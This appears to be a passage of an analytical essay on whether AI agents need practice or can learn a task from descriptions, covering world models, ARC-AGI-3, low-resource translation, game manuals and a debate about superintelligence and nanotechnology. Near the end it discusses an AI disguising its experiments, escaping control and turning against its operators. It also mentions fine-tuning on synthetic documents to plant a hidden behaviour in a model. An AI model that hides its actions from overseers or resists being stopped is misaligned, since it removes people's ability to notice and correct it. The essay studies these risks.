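1. **Prediction.** It learned a world model, which compresses each video frame and predicts how the scene will develop after a given action.
2. **Imitation.** It learned to copy what the players did in 20 tasks, and to predict when a task would succeed.
3. **Simulated practice.** It tried out actions inside the world model and reinforced those that did better than expected.

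The researchers tested the program in the real game, in 1,000 hour-long episodes, guiding it through a fixed sequence of tasks. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained diamonds in 0.7%. Simulated practice helped most with the hardest items. A program that only imitated the players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes, even though it started from a model with broad knowledge of text and images.

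The world model was accurate enough that a person playing inside it with a mouse and keyboard completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall. But the model kept track of only the last 9.6 seconds, and items the player was carrying sometimes changed.

The model learned mostly from watching video. When Hafner and colleagues withheld the record of players' actions for all but 100 hours of the video, it still predicted the effects of actions almost as well as it did with the full record. It also predicted them fairly accurately in two regions of the game where it had seen video but had no record of actions. However, the players in the videos were changing the game world, so the footage was full of interventions.

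Dreamer 4 had no practical experience of its own before the test, but it relied on thousands of hours of other people's. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier version of Dreamer learned from its own play, without human data, and that every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million steps. The paid players' videos used to train Dreamer 4 contain about 183 million frames, at 20 frames a second. The comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that learning offline reduced the total amount of play.

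Offline data also provide little information about actions that nobody took. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* warns that a simulator learned from existing data is only approximately right and can be badly wrong about situations the data don't cover. In one of the thesis's demonstrations, programs were trained to reach two targets in a maze using a record with every leftward move removed. A standard method overestimated the value of the missing moves and reached neither target. A more cautious version, which assigned low values to those moves, reached both by combining parts of the record, but it had no way to determine whether going left would have been quicker.

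*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a learned simulator only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. Researchers can measure how much acting it takes to discover those properties.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, introduced a test that does this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game appears as a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, with no explanation of the rules, the controls or the goal. Thinking is free, but every action counts. If a good human player finished a level in h actions and the AI took a, the AI's score for that level is

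(h / a)²

up to a maximum slightly above 1. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 therefore scores only 1%. Random moves hardly ever succeed, because the designers rejected levels that a random player would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in a setup that let it carry notes forward, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with a different setup, a provider adapter. Memory makes a large difference. An earlier model's score tripled once it could retain its previous reasoning, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with a provider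 adapter, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). With the right setup, AI can work out an unfamiliar game of this kind in about as few actions as a person.

In *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models build a simulator of each game as they play. The model writes the rules it has inferred as a program that predicts the result of every action, and checks the program against everything that has happened so far. It then uses the program to search for a plan, which it follows until a prediction fails. On the 25 public games, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with this method and 58.7% with ordinary coding tools. It used 57% as many actions as the human players.

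The ARC Prize Foundation does not count scores on the public games as progress toward general intelligence, because these games are easier and developers can study them in advance. The comparison between two setups of the same model is still informative, as are the results Zeng and colleagues got when they removed parts of their method.

In one level, a model without the planning tool started with a program that had correctly predicted the results of all 252 recorded actions. It still took 233 actions to finish the level, whereas the complete system took 65. The model knew the rules well enough but still needed to work out what to do, which a computer could calculate without making a move in the game. In another level, the model wrongly assumed that it could use refuelling stations more than once. Without the automatic check on its predictions, it continued for 42 actions after the first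 unexpected result and ran out of energy. More planning with the wrong rule would not have helped, but the result of one action was enough to expose the mistake.

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a game's difficulty lies in finding the rules. It contains 70 text games with hidden rules and goals, many with a sandbox for experiments. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the games. When the researchers told it the rules and the goal, but no strategies, it won 69 and almost stopped using the sandbox. In these games, experimenting was useful mainly because it revealed the structure, as Ruthenis claims. However, the researchers designed the games so that discovering the rules and goal would be the hard part, whereas in chess these are easy to learn.

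### What a capable agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent that acts well must know the structure of its environment. The environment must have finitely many situations, with a way to get from any one to any other, and the probabilities of each action's results must never change. The agent must see which situation it is in and must not choose its actions at random. It must also be able to pursue many goals made up of several steps, such as reaching a broken machine and then finding an engineer.

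Let n be the largest number of steps in such a goal, and suppose that the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate every probability p = p(s′ | s, a) in the environment, with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = ½, n = 101 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most about 0.07. It shrinks as the agent masters longer goals or becomes more reliable.

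In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. In the example of the machine that may break when its operator runs it hard, the agent can press a red button, which wins if the machine breaks on at most k of the next 100 days of hard running, or a blue button, which wins if it breaks on more than k. A capable agent will press blue when k is small and red when k is large. If it switches at about k = 50, the chance of a breakdown must be about one half, so the agent's choices reveal the probability without anyone having to look inside it.

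The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main result to agents that sometimes choose at random and to environments that agents see only in part. It also shows that the result holds for agents that can achieve fewer goals than the original theorem required.

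Ruthenis argues that the structure and the goal determine the heuristics. This theorem goes the other way, from good choices for many goals to the structure. It implies that any general agent produced by trial and error has a model of its environment, even if its designers never intended it to learn one. Richens and colleagues add that an accurate model is enough to find good policies for any well-defined goal without further interaction, which is close to Ruthenis's claim. As with the Bellman equation, though, finding those policies may take too much computation.

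The theorem doesn't specify how an agent gets its model, so practice may still be the only way to get one in most real environments. It also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. Richens and colleagues expect some practical experience to remain necessary. They argue that if nobody can learn an accurate model of an environment in advance, an agent cannot be sure of succeeding at long tasks there and has to keep learning as it acts, which it can do only as fast as the environment responds.

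## Language models that are told how a task works

A system can also learn an environment's structure from someone who has already explored it, as people do when they read a manual. A language model can do this with any task that someone has described in words, so researchers have tried giving models a description instead of practice. Some add the description to the model's training text, while others put it in the prompt, the text the model reads just before it answers.

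### Descriptions in the training data

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) made up seven chatbots and wrote a one-sentence description of each. Pangolin, for example, answers every question in German, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the descriptions without showing it any example replies. They then asked it to reply as one of the chatbots, without saying what that chatbot did or letting the model reason in writing first. To reply as Pangolin, the model had to recall the description and answer in German.

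After training on 300 copies of each description, GPT-3 behaved as described in at most 6% of its replies, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to scoring errors. After training on 300 paraphrases of each description, it behaved as described in 17% of its replies. Larger models did better, and so did models also trained on examples of how some of the other described chatbots behaved. Even small models learned to repeat the descriptions, but they were much worse at acting on them.

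So a description can change a model's behaviour without any examples. However, these descriptions did not have to teach a skill. As Berglund and colleagues acknowledge, GPT-3 could already write German and only had to learn when to use it.

In another experiment, the researchers combined a description with practice. They trained LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, by trial and error to write film reviews as Pangolin. A positive review earned up to 1 point, but a review in German earned 10 more, and the request contained no hint of this. Models that had never read that Pangolin speaks German did not discover the bonus and levelled off at 0.94 points. After 500 rounds of training, models that had read it wrote 88% of their reviews in German and earned about 9.2 points. The description did not mention the reward, but it presumably led the models to try German often enough to find the bonus. After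 this training, these models tended to answer in German even when the request named a different chatbot, much like the rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted.

Researchers now use descriptions in this way to give models particular beliefs and behaviours, following the "synthetic document fine-tuning" method that Rowan Wang and colleagues published in 2025. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the researchers wanted Qwen3.5-27B to output a certain marker, so they invented a setting that would encourage this and summarised it in 11 key facts. Their software produced 75 types of document for each fact, 40 ideas for each type, and one to ten documents for each idea, for a total of at least 33,000 documents. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes a similar procedure, which mixes documents about a behaviour with ordinary web text.

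A person could read 11 facts in a minute, and a language model can often use a fact immediately if it is in the prompt. The large number of documents is therefore probably due more to how slowly training turns text into behaviour than to how hard the behaviour is to work out.

### A language from a grammar book

Kalamang is a Papuan language with almost no presence on the web, so a language model can hardly know it in advance. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues introduced a test in which models translate between Kalamang and English. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the materials include a grammar book, a word list and 375 sentences with translations.

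The test uses chrF, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a correct one. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tanzer's team scored 45.8 for translation into Kalamang, while a linguist working without a model scored 57.0. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, scored 59.1.

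This seemed to show that a model could learn to translate from a description of a language, but the grammar book also contains more than a thousand example sentences with translations. These record how speakers use the language, so they are offline data and not just a statement of its rules. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the examples from the explanations and gave each to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the translations with chrF++, which also takes word order into account, so their figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

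| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The five most similar examples for each word | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but accounted for almost all of its benefit. For translation into Kalamang, a few well-chosen examples scored higher than the whole book with less than 1% of the text. The explanations alone doubled the score compared with an empty prompt, but this may be because they mention some Kalamang words. Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores from how much of the test's vocabulary appeared in the prompt.

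This result doesn't settle whether knowing the structure is enough. A record of use helped more than a statement of the rules, but that may be because grammar is only part of a language's structure. A reader can't work out from word order that *bal* means "dog", and the explanations leave out much of the vocabulary. The word list is also a description, and translations into Kalamang scored almost as high with it as with the examples. Gemini could also use grammatical information when the task called for it. It was best at telling correct sentences from scrambled ones when the prompt contained both the examples and a summary of the language's grammatical features.

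Newer studies have mostly confirmed that examples help more than explanations. Shaw and colleagues tested translation into Kanuri, a Central African language, with a 373-page grammar and 2,001 example sentences. Translations based on the examples rated higher both with native speakers and on automatic measures. The grammar alone was better than nothing but not enough.

Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, asked whether a model could learn to make better use of such materials. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by trial and error to translate languages other than Kalamang with the help of dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages, using the chrF score as the reward. The model's chrF score for translating into Kalamang also rose, from 25.6 to 34.6.

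The Kalamang score fell by 8.4 points when the researchers left the dictionary out of both training and testing, by 7.3 when they left out the examples, and by only 1.5 when they left out the grammar. Grammar may matter more than the 1.5-point drop indicates, because each prompt contained just two passages from a grammar book, chosen by a program that matched strings of text. The program could easily have missed the rule relevant to the sentence.

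Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Grammar*, found a way to make grammar useful to models working with Xibe, a language of northwest China, and Chintang, a language of Nepal. One prompt listed the relevant dictionary entries and grammar rules. Another arranged the same rules as a step-by-step analysis of the sentence, with blanks for the model to fill in as it combined words into phrases. For Chintang, the step-by-step prompt raised the chrF score by up to 11.9 points. The gains for Xibe were smaller, and the smallest model did not benefit consistently.

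The analyses came from databases that already record how the words in each sentence relate to one another. When Pei and colleagues trained models to write such analyses, the models learned the format but often got the content wrong. So these models could use grammar once somebody had worked out how it applied to a sentence, but they were poor at doing that step themselves. In the notation used earlier, they had part of E and lacked a good enough f. The models were all far smaller than the best models of late 2026, which may be better at writing the analyses.

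### Manuals for games

Crafter is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, with 17 actions and 22 achievements, such as collecting iron or making a stone sword. In *SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 learned the game by first reading the academic paper that introduced it and taking notes on anything useful. During play, another program described the screen in words, and GPT-4 answered nine fixed questions before each move, such as which actions looked best and whether it met their requirements.

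| Player | Score | Reward | Training steps in Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5% | 14.3 | not counted |
| SPRING | 27.3% | 12.3 | 0 |
| DreamerV3 | 14.5% | 11.7 | 1 million |
| PPO, a standard learning method | 4.6% | 4.2 | 1 million |
| Random moves | 1.6% | 2.1 | 0 |

The reward is roughly the number of achievements in a game, while the score gives extra weight to rare ones. DreamerV3 found diamonds in Minecraft by learning from its own play. SPRING's lead over DreamerV3 in reward was within the variation between runs, but its lead in score was large, because the paper it was given describes how to make tools that a learner seldom discovers by chance.

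Without the paper, GPT-4 earned a reward of 0.5, less than random play. With only the list of actions and their requirements, it earned 8.2. The nine questions, which the researchers supplied, also mattered. GPT-4 earned only 2.4 when it had the paper but had to choose an action without answering them first.

Wu and colleagues also deleted from GPT-4's notes the rule that a player must stand near a table to make a wooden pickaxe. GPT-4 failed several times, tried other things and eventually discovered the requirement, but the delay lowered its reward to 9.4. Practice made up for the missing rule, as Ruthenis would expect. *SmartPlay* (2023) points out that even the full paper omits the amount of wood needed for a table and the amount of stone needed for a furnace. *AgentKit* (2024) describes a successor to SPRING that reflects on its results and learns during play. The successor earned 80%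 more reward than SPRING when both used GPT-4-turbo.

Gemini 3.1 Pro won nearly every DiG-bench game once it knew the rules and the goal, so the systems of 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. *Gym-V* (2026) compares written rules with a record of play in four games that models see as pictures. In 2048 and FrozenLake, models that could look back at their last few moves but had no written rules did almost as well as when they had both. In Minesweeper, they did better without the rules. In Sokoban, where a player can push a box into a corner and never get it out, the rules still helped. But all four games are well known, so a model that recognises one may already know its rules.

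Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *CL-bench*. Experts wrote 500 texts containing information that models were unlikely to have seen, such as the laws of a fictional country, the manual for an invented drone system or the mechanics of a new game. They also wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on the texts. In a check without the texts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With the texts, the best of ten models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

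This figure makes the models look worse than they are, because tasks had an average of about 17 requirements and a solution had to meet all of them. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. But many of the failures were serious. In one task, a user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that did not exist. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative plan left out the airspace request that the manual required.

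GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks that involved applying stated rules and 18.1% of those that involved finding patterns in data or working with a simulated environment. This fits the view that finding the structure is often harder than using it. But the differences within the rule category were larger. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks about laws and regulations, while most models solved fewer than 15% of those about newly invented mathematics. Both kinds of task come with their rules, but the mathematics probably requires a longer chain of reasoning.

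Adding software around the models has brought modest gains. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve methods of helping models use the texts did little better than putting the whole text in the prompt. According to *Ask Before You Answer* (2026), the best reported result by October 2026 was 28.1%, from a program that had GPT-5.1 list the requirements, check its answer and repair it. GPT-5.1 is a 2025 model, so this result is a poor guide to what the newest models can do. Another method uses self-play to develop a skill for each text before the model answers. On a related set of tasks drawn from everyday life, this took 2.4 to 3.1 million tokens (pieces of words) per task, roughly as much text as 20 books. Simulated practice can therefore take a lot of computation even when the description is complete.

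### Knowing without doing

A model can also work out the right action and then do something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with a task called a multi-armed bandit. The model sees several coloured buttons and has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. Each button gives a random reward that varies around its own average. If the model settles too early on a button that seems good, it may never find a better one.

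A standard solution, UCB (upper confidence bound), scores buttons much as CadiaPlayer scored moves. It adds a bonus for buttons it has seldom tried, so it presses untried buttons first. The researchers asked Gemma2 27B, a Google model, to write out this method, calculate each button's value and press the best one. They counted its reasoning as correct if it calculated the highest value for the right button.

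Gemma2's reasoning was correct 87% of the time. When it was correct, the model still chose the best button in only 21% of cases. In 58%, it made the "greedy" choice, pressing the best of the buttons it had already tried even though it had calculated that it should try a new one. (The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%.)

Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller versions of the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for the payments they received. Both versions came closer to the best possible play. With ten buttons, the smallest version tried about 40% of them before training and about half afterwards. When the researchers added a reward for pressing an untried button, it tried 70%. They conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between knowing and doing. Their evidence is indirect, because they had measured the gap itself in the largest version,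 which they did not train.

The smallest version of Gemma2 also practised tic-tac-toe. Its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Against a strong search program, it went from losing nearly every game to drawing on average. Its training data almost certainly included the rules of tic-tac-toe and plenty of advice about it, so practice clearly produced a skill that training on text had not.

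Other remedies besides practice could also narrow the gap. In the bandit task, a model trained on written examples of UCB's choices did about as well as UCB. The largest version came close to UCB without any training when the researchers made it try every button once at the start. A few lines of code that pressed the button with the highest value the model had calculated would also have helped. So the gap is a weakness in how Gemma2 acts on its conclusions, not evidence that those conclusions lacked something only experience could supply. Someone who judged the model by its explanations would still have greatly overestimated it.

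Gemma2 dates from 2024, but newer models can have the same weakness. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tests whether models can learn rules from examples in text games. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored higher at answering questions about the rules than at acting on them, by 0.10 in one family of tasks and 0.27 in another, on scales from 0 to 1.

### Borrowed experience

The table for Crafter lists zero training steps for SPRING and a million for DreamerV3. These figures are correct for steps in Crafter, but SPRING's model, GPT-4, had already trained on a vast amount of text by people who had played similar games, used real tools and gone hungry. *Mars* (2024) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter's rules. Many of these rules match common sense or Minecraft, so GPT-4 could have learned them from text that doesn't mention Crafter.

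A problem for every experiment in this section is that language models learn from other people's experience. Their training text records what happened when millions of people tried things, so a model that succeeds at a task without practising it has still used that experience. Someone who thinks that skill comes from practice can say that a manual works only because the reader already understands words such as "dig" and "hungry", and that people learned what these words mean by acting in the world.

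A defender of Ruthenis's view can reply that this was never in dispute, because the view is only about what a system can do once it knows the rules and the goal. If the view is right, models should be able to transfer what they know to unfamiliar tasks, and to some extent they can. GPT-5.1 solved almost a quarter of the CL-bench tasks when it had the texts, and such tasks are nearly impossible without them.

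The other view can also explain this success, which makes it weaker evidence than it seems. A new task may consist of familiar parts, as Pangolin's did, and a model could then combine old habits instead of deriving anything from the rules. Tasks in which the old habits are wrong are a better test. *Mars* changed Crafter's rules so that they contradicted common sense. In some of these worlds, GPT-4 did worse when the prompt included the ordinary rules of Crafter. *Mars* suggests that the reminder made it harder for the model to accept what it was seeing. Invented languages are another possible test. Malik Marmonier, Rachel Bawden and Benoît Sagot (2025), cited by Šnajdr and colleagues, found that models can learn such languages from descriptions of their grammar to a measurable extent, but have trouble with complex constructions.

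The ability to use a description may come from practice. In an experiment by Šnajdr and colleagues, trial and error with some languages made a model better at using reference materials for five languages from unrelated families, raising its average score on those five from 18 to 27. A copy trained on correct translations of the same sentences did better in the languages it had trained on, but its average for the other five fell to 9. Practice had improved the model's f, its general procedure for getting from a description to an answer, without adding any knowledge of the five languages. Ruthenis takes f as given, so this result does not contradict the argument, but it gives practice a role that the formula leaves out.

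Researchers could remove some of the experience a language model gets from human writing by leaving all texts about one subject out of its training data. They could then give it a complete description of a task in that subject and compare its performance with that of a model trained on the full data. No experiment can remove all of this experience, because a model can't use the description without first being trained on text.

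## New technology and AI alignment on the first attempt

Ruthenis concludes from the argument about known rules that a superintelligent AI could master a new physical technology on its first attempt, and that people could learn to align such an AI before building one. Neither conclusion follows from the argument alone, because in both cases somebody would first have to learn the relevant structure.

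### A breakthrough without practice

A commenter on *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* pointed out that the post does not name one major engineering breakthrough made without practical experience. The commenter thought that reasoning is enough for toy problems, problems that barely touch the physical world, and problems where people already know the type of solution. They thought experience is necessary when a system is too messy to simulate, when precise physical details matter, or when nobody knows even a rough solution in advance.

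Ruthenis replied with the earlier rocket example, in which engineers learn the physics from small experiments elsewhere. Ruthenis added that inventors already do some of this, since otherwise nobody would have thought of building a rocket prototype, and people would have had to rearrange matter at random until something flew. This is a fair description of invention, but it isn't the example the commenter wanted, because real rocket programmes have destroyed a great many prototypes.

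The commenter also said that physics limits how precisely anyone can know things. Ruthenis answered that no method, including trial and error, can achieve a design that needs more precision than physics allows. But trial and error can work when prediction doesn't. For example, a chip factory can't predict which chips on a wafer will have a fatal defect, but it can test them all and sell the ones that work.

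### Two Mars probes and a bomb

Viking 1 comes closer to what Ruthenis has in mind. In July 1976 it became the first American spacecraft to land on Mars, on NASA's first attempt. NASA had tested many of its parts on Earth. Engineers tried out the parachute high in the atmosphere, where the air is about as thin as it is near the Martian surface. They also rejected the planned landing site because photographs from orbit showed it was too rough. They had plenty of practical experience with the parts but had never landed a spacecraft on Mars.

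Yudkowsky tells the rest of the story in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The engineers knew they could never repair the lander by hand, so they designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction, and NASA permanently lost contact with it.

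Yudkowsky's other example from space is Mars Observer, which NASA launched in September 1992. It went silent 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked through a valve, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant laws of physics and had flown earlier probes, but Yudkowsky argues that no test on Earth would have reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

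In the Castle Bravo test of March 1, 1954, the model itself was wrong. American physicists expected a new hydrogen bomb to release as much energy as about 6 million tons of TNT, but it released as much as about 15 million. They knew that one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, would produce tritium, which feeds the fusion reaction. Over half of the lithium was lithium-7, which they treated as inert, but fast neutrons in the explosion split it and produced more tritium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

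These failures are compatible with Ruthenis's claim that experience is useful only for revealing structure. Firing fast neutrons at a sample of lithium-7 reveals the missing reaction without a bomb, and leaving a valve in contact with fuel for a year might have revealed the leak. But somebody would have had to think of running these experiments. Thousands of valves, materials and reactions could cause problems, and a small experiment tests only what it was designed to test. A full-scale trial also tests for problems that nobody has thought of, which is probably the best argument for practice in engineering. A better reasoner would think of more of these problems in advance, but could not easily tell whether it had thought of them all.

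Yudkowsky's lesson is meant for people who build AI, but it applies equally to an AI that builds new machines. NASA's knowledge of physics could not guarantee success, so an AI should expect some of its own first designs to fail. It can build another machine after a failure unless someone notices and stops it, but people may not get another chance if their first superintelligent AI turns against them.

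### Proteins

Ruthenis's other example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that uses a protein's sequence of amino acids to predict the shape it folds into. Ruthenis argues that AlphaFold learned to do this from data scientists already had, so the data must have contained enough information to predict folding, even though people had not managed to extract it. Existing data might also contain enough information to design nanotechnology.

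AlphaFold is a good example of learning from offline data. It did no experiments, but the version that largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had determined in laboratories over roughly fifty years. It also compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives, so it benefits from natural selection, which is a form of trial and error. No comparable data exists for a kind of machine that nobody has built.

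Yudkowsky used AlphaFold to make a different point in a comment on *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*. He recalled that in 2008 people told him even a superintelligence could not solve protein folding. He had considered it the hardest step toward nanotechnology, and had claimed only that a superintelligence could choose special proteins whose folding was easy to predict. AlphaFold, a much weaker AI, later learned to predict the structures of natural proteins in general. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that some calculation will always be out of reach, but it doesn't show that any particular calculation is feasible.

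Another commenter replied that AlphaFold still makes errors, especially in long loops, and could not predict how proteins fold when they interact. Later versions can predict many of these interactions. The commenter's more lasting point was that small errors accumulate in a project with many steps.

Designing new proteins takes more than predicting the shapes of existing ones. In *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, Pacesa and colleagues (2025) used AlphaFold to design proteins that attach to a chosen target. Depending on the target, 10% to 100% of the designs worked in the laboratory without further rounds of improvement. Antibodies have been harder to design. In *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion*, Bennett, Watson and colleagues (2025) found that their first designs attached only moderately well, and then used mutation and selection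 in the laboratory to get antibodies that attached much more tightly.

In this work, a "first attempt" is usually a batch of designs, only one of which needs to work. The researchers don't have to learn from failures and try again, but they still make many guesses and test them in the laboratory to find the good ones.

The odds are much worse for a machine with many new parts. If it has ten, each with a 50% chance of working, all ten will work about once in a thousand attempts. An engineer can avoid this by testing each part separately, as NASA did with Viking, but those tests are experiments too. A drug also has to do more than attach to its target. As a commenter on Ruthenis's post pointed out, software that screens molecules has lowered the failure rate of new drugs, but most still fail, many in studies on rats and mice.

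### Nanotechnology and the cost of simulation

In this debate, nanotechnology usually means microscopic machines that can build copies of themselves. Some alignment researchers fear that an AI could use them to replace the people who maintain its computers. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that no intelligence could design such a machine without new experiments. An experienced engineer can often design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because its chips behave predictably when used as specified. Nobody has a catalogue of equally well-understood parts for nanomachines.

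A system that knows the laws of physics could try to calculate how such parts would behave. A commenter on *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* objected that the computation needed to simulate electrons grows exponentially, so building the parts and seeing what they do takes fewer resources.

On a grid with ten points in each direction, an electron has 1,000 possible positions. Electrons influence one another, so a full description needs a number for every combination of their positions. For two electrons, that is a million numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them, so describing them takes 10^84 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No conventional computer could store that description or calculate with it.

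Physicists avoid this problem by using approximations. The most popular is density functional theory, which describes how densely electrons fill each part of space instead of every combination of their positions. On the same grid, that takes only 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. But physicists have to approximate how the electrons affect one another. With the simplest common version, the calculated band gap of a material is often off by a factor of two or more. The band gap is the range of energies that a material's electrons cannot have, and it determines the colour of an LED, for example. With GW, a more accurate method, the error for diamond is still about 8%.

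Greater accuracy also takes more computation. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons for the simplest version, and with the fourth power for GW. If a supercomputer needs a minute for 100 electrons with the simplest version, it will need about two years for 10,000. Under the same assumptions, GW would take about 19,000 years.

These figures make it unlikely that an AI could simulate a whole nanomachine electron by electron, unless it had a large quantum computer, which might handle such problems much better. But a designer might not need to, because, as another commenter on the nanobot post explained, only the basic building blocks need detailed simulation. Engineers study the flow of charge inside a transistor in detail, but they use a much simpler description of each transistor when they design a circuit. They can also check a quick approximation against a more accurate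 one, or against published measurements.

Designers also have an advantage over forecasters, because they can choose what they will have to predict. The behaviour of an arbitrary molecule may be impossible to calculate, but a designer can look for a molecule whose behaviour is easy to predict, as with Yudkowsky's specially chosen proteins. A designer can also leave a margin for error, as engineers do when they make a bridge stronger than it needs to be.

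Even so, some of the necessary facts will probably have to be measured. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, points out in a passage quoted in the same discussion that engineers look up the strength of a particular grade of steel, or pull a sample until it breaks, rather than calculating it. They then use the result to calculate how a new bridge will behave. The bridge may well stand at the first attempt, but only because someone has already tested the steel.

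The commenter who raised the problem of electrons accepted that an AI could need far fewer experiments than people do. It could build a library of small structures, measure them and use the results to predict the properties of many others. The commenter said the dispute was about whether an AI could compress 500 years of research into five weeks or only into 50 years.

That difference matters for safety because people would have much longer to notice what the AI was doing. The nanobot post estimates that the AI's operators could delay the technology by years. An AI might try to disguise its experiments as something harmless, but the post argues that most of the knowledge it needs would come only from experiments on nanomachines. The post also concedes that an AI could cause enormous harm without nanotechnology, for example by starting a pandemic or turning people against one another.

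### The five views that Ruthenis attacks

Ruthenis wrote the post against five views that often go together. The argument has more force against some of them than others:

| View | What the argument does to it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can make strong predictions about superintelligent AI, because nothing like it has existed | Removes one reason for the view, but does not show that anyone knows enough to make such predictions |
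| Nobody can align a very capable AI without having one to experiment on, so racing to build one is right | Shows that a solution in advance may be possible in principle, but not that people can find one |
| An AI will need long experimentation to master something like nanotechnology, so people will have chances to stop it | Refutes it only where existing data already reveal enough of the structure |
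| Systems can improve only by trial and error, so their abilities will not jump suddenly | Contradicts the first half, but gives no reason to expect a jump |
| Today's training methods produce a special tangle of heuristics, which people may never be able to interpret | Suggests that other methods could produce heuristics too, but does not make a trained network any easier to understand |

Someone can hold some of these views and reject others. One commenter agreed that strong predictions are impossible and that trained networks are special in some way, but did not think an AI would need long experimentation to develop new technology.

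The argument is weakest where Ruthenis applies it to predictions about AI. Ruthenis says that people can predict a disaster they have never experienced if they have studied the problem long enough to infer its structure. That is true of some disasters. For example, astronomers can predict the damage from an asteroid because they know its mass and speed and understand collisions. Nobody knows as much about how a superintelligent AI would think, and the dispute is over whether people can infer enough from what they do know.

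Even if nobody could align a very capable AI without experimenting on one, it would not follow that people should race to build one. If the first experiment might kill everyone, the need to experiment would be a reason not to start.

### Learning from weaker systems

Several commenters thought Ruthenis had argued against the wrong people. One wrote that no reasonable person expects us to be safe because a vastly superhuman AI would be slowed down by having to run experiments. People who are hopeful about trial and error usually expect that researchers will first have to align systems only somewhat more capable than people, and can learn from those. The commenter did see a real disagreement over whether experimenting on powerful systems when they arrive is more valuable than working on theory and analogous cases now.

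Another commenter largely agreed with Ruthenis that people overrate experience, but said that how much experience each field needs is an empirical question, and one that researchers often investigate for important fields. This seems right and fits the engineering cases, where circuit boards need few trials and drugs need many, although the same laws of physics apply to both. But the commenter doubted that we could learn much from such findings about the limits of a superintelligence.

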